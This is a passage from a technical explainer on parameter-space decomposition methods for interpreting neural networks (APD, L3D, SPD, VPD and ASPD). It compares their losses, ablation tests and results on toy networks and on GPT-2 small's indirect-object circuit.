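The directions are almost exactly right, since a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4°. But the columns are too short, by about 11% in the small network and 6% in the larger one, which is called shrinkage. The components still add up to W, so the missing parts must be in other components.

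The pentagon example suggests how they get there. Running component 1 alone removes the stray values at outputs 2 and 5, but this counts as an error under the minimality loss, which compares the second run's output with the original network's, interference included. Component 1 can reduce the error by including a little of columns 2 and 5. Faithfulness then requires the other components to contain that much less of those columns. Braun and colleagues suspect that this happens as part of a trade-off between reproducing the output and keeping the Schatten penalty low.

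The small network was also hard to decompose. To get these results, the researchers had to calculate attributions from the components instead of from the original network, a change that didn't help in other settings. They blame the difficulty on heavy interference in two dimensions, and they found larger toy networks less sensitive.

One test of whether APD can find mechanisms that span layers used a network built by hand to compute four functions, with ten neurons for each function, typically spread over two layers. APD produced four components that each captured mostly one function, although some weights ended up in the wrong component. This run was chosen from many, and small changes in the settings gave very different results, so it shows that APD can find such mechanisms but not that it does so reliably.

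### Why APD did not scale

Memory is the most obvious obstacle. Every component is as large as the network, so, as The Cognitive Revolution host Nathan Labenz pointed out to Sharkey, splitting a model with a billion weights into a million components would take a quadrillion numbers. Braun and colleagues argue that explaining a whole network with sparse autoencoders would also take a lot of resources, because every layer would need its own dictionary. They also expected later versions to save memory by using low-rank components.

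Choosing k is also difficult, because APD tends to spread one mechanism over several components if k is too high and to combine several mechanisms in one if k is too low. In a toy network, researchers can work out a sensible value from how often each input is on, but Bushnaq and colleagues note in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that nobody would usually know the right value for a realistic model. The cut-off also makes training unstable, because a tiny change in the weights can swap one component in the top k for another and abruptly change the output of the second run.

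Gradient-based estimates of a component's importance can also be badly wrong. Sharkey's example is an attention head that attends almost entirely to one position. Suppose the head can attend to two positions, and a component gives the first one a lead of 10 in the score that determines attention. The head then puts 99.995% of its attention there. Because the attention can hardly go any higher, the gradient is close to zero, and the estimate is that removing the component would lower the attention by 0.05 percentage points. Actually removing it would lower the attention to 50%. APD would therefore underestimate the component's importance by a factor of about a thousand.

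Poor attributions make it harder to close the loophole with the 99 unrelated networks. Labenz worried that the components might learn a new algorithm while a rarely used component made up the difference from the original weights. Sharkey called this a reasonable concern for APD and said he did not know whether it happened in practice. Testing every combination of ablations would show whether it does but take far too many runs, so APD relies on the gradient estimates.

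APD does not treat all layers equally either. Rank depends on how the weights are divided into matrices, so APD can penalize a computation spread over two layers more than the same computation in one. Braun and colleagues say this may make mechanisms that span layers harder to find, which weakens one of their reasons for working in parameter space.

### A new definition of a feature

Braun and colleagues also redefine a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This definition allows for features that people do not understand, and it does not depend on what a larger network would do. It should also exclude arbitrary combinations such as "cat or car", unless the network has a mechanism for the combination.

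Suppose one rank-one piece of a layer reads the direction for cats, another reads the direction for cars, and the two write in different directions. Merging them gives a rank-two matrix, which requires an extra α bits for every picture that contains only a cat or only a car. Pictures with both are rare, so merging increases the total number of bits. The network therefore has separate features for "cat" and "car" rather than one feature for "cat or car".

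It is harder to say what happens if both pieces write in the same direction, u, as they would if a single neuron fired for either animal or vehicle. With c and r for the directions that the pieces read, their sum is

ucᵀ + urᵀ = u(c + r)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one. Merging the components doesn't increase the description length when only a cat or only a car is present, and it reduces the length when both are, so "cat or car" counts as a feature under the description-length formula. The practical penalty leads to the opposite conclusion. If c, r and u have length 1 and c and r are perpendicular, the merged matrix has a singular value of 1.41 and each separate piece has a singular value of 1. With p = 1, the penalty for a picture of a cat is 1.41 if the pieces are merged and 1 if they are separate.

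So the definition can settle "cat or car" only after researchers choose a measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that rank alone can fail to separate independent mechanisms, and they add a penalty on how often each rank-one piece is active.

### Steps in an algorithm

A component can also be active without representing any particular property of the input. Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in the network's algorithm. Their example is a layer that applies one linear map to activations with d dimensions. A transcoder can keep reducing its loss by adding latents for ever more specific inputs. APD would do best with a single component of rank d for the whole map. Adding more would not help, because the components would no longer add up to the weights.

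Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as seven directions arranged in a circle, so rotating any day's direction by one seventh of a turn gives the next day's. Sharkey expects an SAE or a similar method to find a separate latent for each day and miss the operation they share. A weight component of rank two could perform the rotation for all seven. The same network may have other mechanisms that respond only to Monday, so the plane of the circle and a single direction within that plane can both be useful for describing the network.

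A transcoder latent is active when its input exceeds a threshold, whereas a component in APD is active when it affects the network's output. Researchers have to run the rest of the network to find out whether an APD component is active. Two components could receive equally strong inputs, yet only one might count as active because later layers discard the other's contribution.

The new definition also leaves out some things that researchers usually call features. In the layer with the identity matrix, the single mechanism is active on almost every input, so none of the five input properties activates a mechanism of its own. These properties are features of the layers before and after, which have a separate mechanism for each, but not of the layer they pass through. Someone who wants to know what information is available at that point would still need the five directions.

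Braun and colleagues hope that mechanisms will also explain why feature directions lie where they do. For example, the SAE latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to latents for physics, Germany and famous people. They suggest this is because the network applies its physics mechanisms to anything along the physics direction. They did not test this, as they decomposed only toy networks.

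### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) choose directions in parameter space in another way. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, they look for changes to the weights that strongly affect the output on some inputs and barely affect it on others. They call their method L3D and the directions it finds subnetworks.

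L3D compares the output for each input x with a reference output y, which is the network's output for another input chosen at random. It then calculates how the difference between them would change with each weight:

g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y)

The resulting gradient g has one entry for every weight. L3D is in effect a sparse autoencoder for these gradients. It learns a set of low-rank directions and can approximately rebuild each g from only a few of them.

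L3D's subnetworks do not have to add up to the network's weights. L3D is as likely to find a direction as its opposite, because either one can rebuild the gradient. It therefore identifies changes to the weights that would affect the output, whereas APD is meant to divide up the existing weights.

On a network with five inputs and two hidden dimensions, L3D found five subnetworks, one for each input, with directions nearly parallel to the original columns. It rebuilt the gradients with 19% error, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference. They also note that this network is an easy test because each weight belongs to only one mechanism. The same limitation applies to APD's results on this network, although Braun and colleagues also decomposed a toy network that computes more functions than it has neurons.

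Chrisman and colleagues therefore trained a network with ten inputs, five hidden dimensions and ten outputs, in which every output was a different weighted sum of the inputs. Mechanisms for different inputs had to share weights. L3D again found one subnetwork for each input, this time with an error of 6.4%. The weighting factors they calculated from the subnetworks closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).

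They then tried the method on parts of two real models. They split one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks, with an error of 40%. One subnetwork had its strongest effects after "Once upon", where the model predicts "a", and another after "Thank", where it predicts "you". Most of the others also seemed to have a recognisable function, but the researchers judged this only from the texts on which each had the most effect. For a block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, but many of the subnetworks were harder to interpret. These were quick trials with little tuning, so the large errors may be due more to the settings than to the method.

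L3D relies on gradients as heavily as APD does, and a gradient describes the effects of only very small changes to the weights. The researchers tested larger changes in a toy network that squares its inputs. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the output that subnetwork was responsible for, though large enough moves began to affect other outputs.

The two criteria can also give different units. When a layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix, the gradient with respect to that matrix is a rank-one matrix whose input direction is h. In the layer with the identity matrix, h is one of the five feature directions when only one input is on. The gradients therefore fall into five groups, and L3D would probably find five subnetworks, although Chrisman and colleagues did not try it on this network. Description length gives only one mechanism for the same four weights.

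## How stochastic and adversarial ablation find the components

APD and L3D both use gradients to estimate how the weights affect the output. Two later methods ablate parts of the weights and measure how the output changes. Bushnaq and two colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025. In May 2026, the same three researchers and five others published adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken. There are too many possible ablations to test them all, so SPD chooses them at random, and VPD also searches for the ones that change the output most.

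### Subcomponents and causal importance

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

This solves APD's memory problem, because a subcomponent of a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes only 2,000 numbers to store. C can be larger than the rank of the matrix, which allows for superposition. But if a mechanism has a rank above one or spans several layers, researchers have to assemble it from its subcomponents afterwards.

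SPD also removes k, APD's preset number of active components. Instead, it predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, shrinking the subcomponent by any amount should leave the output unchanged. If g is 0.95, it can be shrunk by up to 5%, and if g is 1, it must stay at full strength.

Measuring these scores directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a tiny neural network for each subcomponent to predict its score. This network receives a single number, v·a, which measures how far the activation a points along the direction that the subcomponent reads. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

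m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, so the mask falls anywhere between g and 1 with equal probability. A subcomponent with a score of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with a score of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. SPD adds up the masked subcomponents to get a new set of matrices, then runs the network with them.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an online explanation of SPD, describes two ways an ablation can be harmless. The activation may not point along the direction the subcomponent reads, or later parts of the network may erase the ablation's effect. Both happen in the pentagon network. Each subcomponent of W reads one input and has no effect when that input is off. The subcomponents of Wᵀ read the overlapping pentagon directions, but the ReLU removes most of the interference.

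When the SPD paper came out, a reader objected that if the parts of a matrix must add up to the matrix, SPD can never find more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that SPD returns one whole linear map only if the network uses the matrix that way. If a nonlinearity follows the matrix, the network may be able to do without many parts of it separately. They had seen SPD find more parts than rows or columns in an early test on a tiny language model, though none of the toy networks in the paper has that many.

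### The four losses

Each training step runs the original network, predicts the scores, draws random masks and runs the masked network. It then adjusts the subcomponents and the small predicting networks to reduce four losses:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W − u₁v₁ᵀ − … − u_Cv_Cᵀ)²

L_stochastic = D(output with every matrix masked, original output)

L_layerwise = average over the matrices of D(output with only that matrix masked, original output)

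L_importance = Σ |g|ᵖ

The first is APD's faithfulness loss, averaged over all N weights. D again measures the difference between two outputs, and for language models it is usually the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The layerwise loss helps because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal. The last loss adds up the scores of all the subcomponents. Without it, the predicting networks could give every subcomponent a score of 1, and SPD would never ablate anything. The total is

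L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁L_stochastic + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance

One set of random masks per step is enough in practice.

The losses shape the subcomponents as well as the scores. Suppose that, early in training, one subcomponent of the pentagon network contains column 1 of W and a little of column 2. When only input 2 is on, ablating this subcomponent slightly changes the output, so its score can't fall to zero without causing an error. The importance loss still pushes the score down, and gradient descent can remove the resulting error by moving the bit of column 2 into the subcomponent that already handles input 2.

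The importance loss also treats splitting differently from the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If both use p = 2, an SAE could split a latent with an activation of 1 into two copies with activations of 0.5 each, which would cut the penalty from 1 to 0.5. If SPD splits a subcomponent in half, the network still needs both halves, so each has a score of 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2.

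### SPD on the pentagon network

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the pentagon network. Five came to match the five columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine between the subcomponents and the columns was 1.000 in both this network and the larger one with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions. The average length ratio was 0.993 in the small network and 1.010 in the larger one, compared with about 0.9 for APD.

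SPD avoids APD's shrinkage because it penalizes the scores rather than the size of the weights. It needs no penalty on singular values, since a rank-one matrix already has the lowest possible rank. SPD also gave the same result with different random seeds and needed less tuning. But the mechanisms of these networks were known beforehand, which made it easy to tell when the settings were right.

### Why every combination matters

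A wrong decomposition can pass the simpler test of fully ablating all the supposedly unimportant components at once, for example if two of them cancel. Suppose the output on some input is a single number, and three components contribute to it: C adds 3, A adds 2 and B subtracts 2.

| Components kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C (the whole network) | 3 |
| C | 3 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 1 |

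Ablating A and B together changes nothing, so both would be unimportant under the simpler test. But ablating either one alone changes the output by 2, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as causally important on this input. If A and B had importance scores of 0, random masks would produce an average squared error of 0.67. The error disappears only if both scores rise to 1, which training will favour if the penalty on importance is small enough.

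They also describe an artificial decomposition that can be built without looking inside the network. It extends the earlier example of 99 unrelated networks to a separate component for every training input. Each component produces the network's output on its own input, and has a score of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. As before, one last component makes up the difference from the original weights, and its score is always 0. Ablating all the unimportant components at once leaves the output unchanged, even though the decomposition is only a lookup table of the training data and gives no information about a new input.

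A similar trick works on the layer with the two-by-two identity matrix. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* suggests arranging components in a circle, and the five pentagon directions work. Component i keeps only the part of an activation that points along direction i. When only input 1 is on, the activation h lies along direction 1, so component 1 returns it unchanged. Each single input therefore needs only one component, whereas if the matrix were split into two rank-one components without the trick, a single input would usually need both. The five components add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so a sixth component, −1.5 times the identity, is added to make the sum equal the identity.

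The layer's output can be wrong when we ablate only some of the five supposedly unimportant components. If we keep components 1 and 6 but ablate the other four, the layer returns −0.5h. If we ablate only component 6, it returns 2.5h. When the masks for the five components are random, the output is correct on average, but the typical error is 56% of the length of h. SPD would therefore give this decomposition a large stochastic loss.

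The simpler test is also poor evidence in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training for it directly trivially gives an almost perfect score, so they leave it out of the training loss. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) warns of a related danger when researchers decompose a model using only a few examples. Most of the model is then unused, and training can fill the unused components with computation that the original model never performed.

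### Searching for the most damaging masks

Random masks can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 subcomponents have scores of 0, and each shifts an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel and the typical error is 0.29. Keeping the 50 subcomponents that shift the output up and ablating the 50 that shift it down gives an error of 5, but random sampling would almost never produce this combination.

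Bushnaq and colleagues met this problem when they applied SPD to language models. After training with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing, even though these masks ablated only parts that were supposed to be unimportant. VPD therefore uses a second optimiser that works against the first. It starts with some values of r, calculates how the error changes with each of them, and moves them in the direction that increases the error. This is gradient ascent. Each r has to stay between 0 and 1, so the search can't touch a subcomponent with a score of 1. The adversarial loss is the error under the masks it finds:

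L_adversarial = D(output with the most damaging masks found, original output)

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the search as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the predicted scores. VPD also keeps the random masks, because training on the adversarial loss alone tends to stall early and can fail to optimize the average case. At each step it masks a random selection of the matrices, which replaces SPD's separate layerwise loss without adding compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* had already applied random masks to subsets of the matrices.

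An unrestricted search would be too strict, because it would count too many subcomponents as important. In the example with 100 subcomponents, the shifts might be ordinary interference from circuits that the network isn't using on this input. Interference is harmless as long as it roughly cancels, so we shouldn't call all 100 subcomponents important just because removing a particular 50 would stop it from cancelling. Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic errors, which affect many inputs, not accidents of one input.

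They do this by making the same masks work on many inputs. To evaluate a decomposition, they search for the one set of r values that does the most damage across a whole batch of texts. This search would take too long during training, so they instead keep a set of r values for each slot in the batch and update it three times per step. Each slot gets new text at every step, so values tuned to one text soon stop being useful. They admit that this shortcut has no theoretical justification. The search could get stuck during training at r values that no longer do damage, so they start a fresh search for each evaluation.

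Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with an otherwise identical run without the adversarial loss. VPD reproduced the model's predictions better, especially when the masks removed most of the unimportant subcomponents. The adversarial search also seemed important for identifying which subcomponents a prediction depends on. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which ablate at random or remove as much as they can. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on a few attribution graphs from one small model.

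### A larger predictor and a leftover component

Each of SPD's small predicting networks receives only one number as input. That number doesn't show whether a later layer will cancel a subcomponent's effect, so the network may score the subcomponent too high. VPD replaces these networks with one transformer that receives the activations from every layer and every position in the text, including later positions. The dimensions given in the paper imply that this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, compared with the 28 million being decomposed in the language model.

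The predictor is about 19 times as large as what it helps to explain, so it could compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of subcomponents. The masks are meant to prevent this. A score of 0 lets a subcomponent's mask take any value rather than switching the subcomponent off, so the predictor can't use that score to guarantee that the subcomponent is absent. The protection is weaker if the search misses damaging masks.

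VPD also makes sure that the parts of each matrix add up exactly. In SPD the faithfulness loss makes the total nearly right. VPD defines a leftover part, called the Δ-component, for each matrix:

Δ = W − u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ − … − u_Cv_Cᵀ

Δ always has a score of 0, so the random and adversarial masks ablate it like any other unimportant part. If Δ contained something the network needed, ablating it would change the output and raise the losses. This addresses Labenz's worry that, in APD, a rarely used component could make up the difference between the network's weights and a newly invented algorithm. But Δ can have any rank, so it has more room for hidden computation than a subcomponent. VPD therefore keeps Δ small by adding a loss, L_Δ, equal to the average of Δ's squared entries.

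### Separating merged circuits

A rank-one subcomponent can still contain several unrelated circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a network from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, in which only one circuit runs at a time. Each circuit passes data back and forth between two blocks of neurons, and a large negative bias switches off the other blocks. In one version, layers 21 neurons wide hold 64 circuits, each with a rank-one matrix. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and those in a group share the neurons they read from or write to. If eight circuits write in the same direction, their matrices add up to a single rank-one matrix, just as the pieces for "cat" and "car" did. Eight subcomponents can therefore replace all 64. Each input needs exactly one subcomponent either way, and the importance loss is the same, so VPD would have no reason to separate the eight unrelated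 circuits in each subcomponent.

The frequency loss supplies the reason. Let s be the number of positions in a batch where a subcomponent is important. (More exactly, s adds up |g|ᵖ over the positions.) For a batch with M positions, the loss is

L_frequency = (1/M) Σ s log₂(1 + s)

The logarithm gives one frequently active subcomponent a higher penalty than several that split its activations among them. Suppose there are 6,400 positions and each circuit runs at 100 of them.

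| Decomposition | Uses of each subcomponent | Importance loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 merged subcomponents | 800 | 1 | log₂801 ≈ 9.65 |
| 64 separate subcomponents | 100 | 1 | log₂101 ≈ 6.66 |

Separating the circuits lowers the frequency loss by about 3, which is log₂8.

Description length offers one justification for the logarithm. A computer stores weights with limited precision, and a rounding error in a subcomponent adds to the total error every time the network uses that subcomponent. A subcomponent used more often therefore needs more bits to keep the total error within the same limit, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of its use. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one. Even with the loss, some of their subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activation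 pointed along the direction they read and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

The frequency loss also favours separate subcomponents for "cat" and "car" because each is active less often than a merged one, whereas the description-length formula would favour merging them.

With all its parts, the VPD loss is

L_VPD = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

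During training, p falls gradually from 2 to 0.4. A score of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the importance loss at p = 2 and 0.40 at p = 0.4. Training is easier at the start, when small scores add little to the loss, and later stages push those scores to zero.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, such as the two that make up the identity matrix. In toy networks researchers can see which ones belong together. VPD comes with an algorithm for doing this in other networks, based on the description length that Braun and colleagues proposed for APD. The cost of dividing the subcomponents into k groups is

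cost = Σ s(log₂k + αr)

Here r is the number of subcomponents in a group, and s is the number of positions where at least one of them is important. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put each subcomponent in a group of its own.
2. Calculate how merging each pair of groups would change the cost.
3. Merge one pair, usually one of the cheapest few. Some randomness helps the algorithm avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice.
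4. Repeat until only one group is left.
5. Go back to the point where further merging started to raise the cost, and use the groups from that stage.

As with APD, the result depends on α. Consider two subcomponents that are important equally often, and let q be the chance that one is important when the other is. Merging them lowers the cost if

α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂k) / 2

With 10,000 groups, an α of about 6.6 merges them if q is above 0.5, and an α of about 60 merges them only if q is above 0.9. Neither value is obviously right. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own.

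The algorithm also counts two subcomponents as active together only if they are important at the same position in the text. Attention compares a query from one position with a key from another, so the query and key parts of a single mechanism may never be important at the same position. In that case, the algorithm would leave them in separate groups.

Grouping subcomponents after training causes a less obvious problem. Suppose components A and B, which cancel on one input, are really two subcomponents of one mechanism. If they were grouped during training, VPD would only have to ablate them together, and the mechanism would count as unimportant on that input. Because VPD groups them only afterward, it has to ablate them separately and counts both as important. Whether a subcomponent is important therefore depends partly on which others belong to the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues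 don't know whether this matters much in practice, and they suggest that later methods could group subcomponents during training.

An ablation test can distinguish two parts only if some inputs need one and not the other. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them at every position.

### From one input to many

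The strict ablation requirement makes it possible to combine explanations. An attribution graph explains only one prompt, and researchers would like to combine many such explanations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) identifies a central obstacle to doing this with feature-based methods. Some weights between features exist only because the features are in superposition, and these interference weights complicate any account that covers more than a specific example. The three researchers studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid them.

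With parameter components, the argument for combining explanations is short. Let S₁ be the set of components that are important on input x₁, and S₂ the set for x₂. Mechanistic faithfulness requires every set that contains S₁ to give roughly the original output on x₁. The union of S₁ and S₂ contains S₁, so it gives the right output on x₁. It also contains S₂, so it gives the right output on x₂:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂)

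The same reasoning applies to any number of inputs. If every permitted set reproduces the output to within some limit, the union stays within the same limit, and errors do not build up as inputs are added.

Explanations that pass the simpler test can fail when combined, as the cancelling components show. Let x₁ be the input in the table, where C alone gives the correct output of 3, and suppose that another input, x₂, needs A and C. Under the simpler test, C alone explains x₁. Combining the two explanations gives A and C, which produce 5 on x₁ instead of 3. Under the strict requirement, the explanation of x₁ already includes A, B and C, so the explanation of x₂ adds no components and the output is still 3.

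Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start by explaining single inputs, then combine those explanations to cover narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. Combining the components used on every input would give every component the model ever uses, so the result would be no shorter than the full list. Explanations would be shorter for narrow behaviours whose inputs share most of their components.

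The argument also needs the strict requirement to hold, but in Bushnaq and colleagues' language model it holds only partly. Searches of about 20 steps did limited damage, but searches of 160 steps or more found masks that changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to these searches is enough. They suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations someone might realistically make, such as removing the parts a model uses for biology. For combining explanations, the ablations that matter are those that keep the components other inputs need, and one of their proposals is to concentrate the search on these.

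## The view that features and weight components belong to one description

Finding a feature shows what information a network has at some point, but not which weights produce it or use it later. The directions in a weight component mean little until we know what activations along them represent. Cao and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for features and components together. They also expect activations to help researchers choose among the many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces.

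### Reading, gating and writing

Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), describes a component by a direction v that it reads, a direction u that it writes, and a gate g that depends on the input. When an activation x enters the matrix W, the components together approximate the output y = Wx:

ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + g_C(v_C·x)u_C

To connect components with features, Cao and colleagues start from a causal test. Suppose we have a dictionary of F features for some nearby activations. If those activations come after the matrix, we can remove a component and see how much each feature changes. If they come before it, we can remove a feature and see how much each component's gate changes:

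write effect of component c on feature i = aᵢ − (aᵢ without component c)

read effect of feature i on component c = g_c − (g_c without feature i)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i. In a good decomposition, each component would have sizeable effects for only a few features, and those features would show what it reads or writes. The ideal loss therefore penalizes the size of every effect:

L_ground = L_c + (λ/CF) Σ |effect for each pair of a feature and a component|

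The sum is averaged over inputs and positions in the text, and L_c stands for other losses that constrain the decomposition.

Training on this loss would take too much computation. For one matrix of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, Cao and colleagues use 24,576 components and the same number of features, which makes about 604 million pairs. Removing one component shows its effect on every feature at once, but each training step would still need thousands of extra runs.

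### One code for features and components

ASPD avoids these tests by giving each component a feature of its own. An encoder turns an activation r into a sparse code s, much as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. Entry c of the code gives the strength of feature c, and component c is on whenever that entry is above zero. Training minimises two errors together:

L_ASPD = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

The first is the error in the matrix's output. The second is the error in rebuilding r from the code, which forces the code to describe the activations as well as switch components on and off. A top-k rule keeps the code sparse, with an average of 32 active entries.

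The activation r usually comes from the residual stream, not from the matrix's own input. When Cao and colleagues computed the gates from activations inside an attention block or MLP, most components could become nearly dead, active on only a few unrelated tokens. They suspect that those activations contain too little information to support a varied dictionary.

The shared code guarantees less than the ideal loss does. If removing a feature means setting its entry to zero, this switches off only that feature's component, so the read effects are as sparse as possible by definition. The write effects have no similar guarantee. Cao and colleagues therefore trained separate SAEs on the matrices' outputs and paired components with the features they most affected. A language model judged the texts that activated each pair to be more alike than those for random pairs, but on Gemma 2 2B the difference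 was only 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 3.

ASPD measures the first error at the matrix itself, so, unlike VPD, it does not have to send a training signal back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues say this is why ASPD's components were easier to interpret than VPD's on larger models.

### The transcoder as a special case

Cao and colleagues also argue that a transcoder is already a parameter decomposition. Leave out the biases, and a transcoder's output is

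ŷ = ReLU(e₁·x)d₁ + ReLU(e₂·x)d₂ + … + ReLU(e_C·x)d_C

Here e_c is the direction that latent c reads and d_c is the direction it writes. Applying ReLU to e_c·x is the same as multiplying it by a gate that is 1 when e_c·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each latent is therefore a component with v = e_c, u = d_c and an on/off gate.

ASPD becomes a transcoder when the gate reads the matrix's own input, each component uses the same direction for gating and reading, and λ is zero. ASPD is more general because a component can switch on in response to one direction and read another.

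The algebra is correct, but it relies on two simplifications. The less important one is the missing bias. With a bias of −1, a latent whose direction gives 3 has an activation of 2, so it no longer equals a gate times v·x. (JumpReLU avoids this, because it leaves values above its threshold unchanged.)

Cao and colleagues' transcoders also differ from ordinary ones in what they replace. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* used transcoders to approximate a whole MLP layer, which has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Cao and colleagues train theirs on the output of a single matrix. The latents of an ordinary transcoder could not add up to the MLP's weights even in principle, because each latent maps the layer's input straight to its output, and no single matrix in the MLP does that. Bushnaq and colleagues object to transcoders because of this mismatch.

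Even for a single matrix, the components only have to give roughly the right output on the activations that occur in practice, and they don't have to add up to W. If 32 rank-one components are active, their sum has a rank of at most 32, whereas W may have a rank in the hundreds.

In the layer with the identity matrix, for example, ASPD could give each of the five features a component that reads the feature's direction and writes it back. When one input is on, its component returns the activation unchanged, and both errors are zero. These are the pentagon components of the trick that SPD's random ablations detect, but ASPD has no such test.

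The difference matters for editing because Cao and colleagues remove a component by subtracting uvᵀ from the real weight matrix, which has no gates. In this layer, subtracting component 1 would remove the output for input 1, as intended, but it would also change the output by 31% of its length when input 2 or 5 is on alone, and by 81% for input 3 or 4. ASPD would therefore list five components that could not be removed independently.

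### Units or constraints

Transcoder latents, ASPD components and VPD subcomponents all read one direction and write another, but they have to meet different conditions. The table describes Cao and colleagues' reformulation of the transcoder for a single matrix.

| | Transcoder | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate or score depends on | the matrix's input | the residual stream | activations from every layer |
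| The code must also rebuild activations | no | yes | no |
| Components must add up to the weights | no | no | yes |
| Inactive components must be removable in any combination | no | no | yes |
| Training compares | the matrix's output | the matrix's output | the model's final output |

A VPD score of zero also differs from an ASPD gate of zero. The score allows a subcomponent to stay at any strength, whereas the gate removes the component from the calculation, and the remaining components may give the right answer only because it is gone. The gates therefore add a nonlinearity that the matrix does not have.

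The disagreement is mostly about constraints, but those constraints determine which units a method finds. In the identity layer, ASPD's losses would allow five components, while VPD's would favour two that belong to one mechanism.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the two missing requirements help. They added each as a loss to their version of the transcoder. They then gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same component, and measured how well it could pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

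| Training | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With the loss for adding up to the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With the ablation loss | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

They left both losses out of ASPD because of these results and mixed ones for VPD. But they never tried the losses on ASPD, and could add only random ablations to the transcoder, not VPD's adversarial search. The low scores also don't show that the ablation requirement is wrong. A transcoder latent is inactive whenever e·x is negative, even when its magnitude is large, so switching inactive latents back on can cause large errors. Cao and colleagues concede that the requirement would make components independent and prevent feature splitting, but are unsure whether anyone can find such components in practice.

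Another version of the joint view keeps features and components separate. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, start from a weakness of transcoders at Anthropic. To explain addition, their transcoders had used a latent for each very specific sum, such as a 6 plus a 9 giving a last digit of 5, even though the model might apply one simple operation to all numbers. They replaced the MLP with a set of larger linear maps, each with its own gate:

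output = Σ φ(e_t·x − b_t) U_tV_t x

Here φ is the gate's activation function, b_t is its threshold, and the matrix U_tV_t has a rank between 32 and 512. These transforms carry features from one layer to the next, so researchers would study them alongside the features of an SAE. In tests on one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower errors than transcoders that had the same number of active units and were trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The comparison favors the mixtures because it counts a transform of rank 512 as one unit.

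ASPD could not express this kind of sharing directly. It pairs every feature with one rank-one component, so a rotation that advances all seven days of the week would need several components even if the network used it as one operation. ASPD assumes that features and components match one to one, but whether they do depends on the network.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues tried ASPD on a behaviour of GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out which attention heads matter for this task and how they pass information to one another, but not which parts of the heads' weights produce the behaviour.

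ASPD split each of the 72 weight matrices in the model's attention blocks and MLPs into 6,144 components, 442,368 in total. In an attention head, queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices copy information from there. Cao and colleagues looked for the query and key components that contributed most to each head's attention, and the output components that most affected the choice between Mary and John. The table shows one head of each main kind. H5.5 is head 5 in layer 5, counting from zero.

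| Head | Attends from | To | Query and key components | Output components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | "John" on both sides | repeated name |
| H4.11 | "went" | first "John" | "follows a name" and "name" | follows a name |
| H5.5 | second "John" | "went" | "name" and "follows a name" | name in a repeated sequence |
| H8.6 | final "to" | second "John" | "preposition" and "name, especially if repeated" | suppress certain names |
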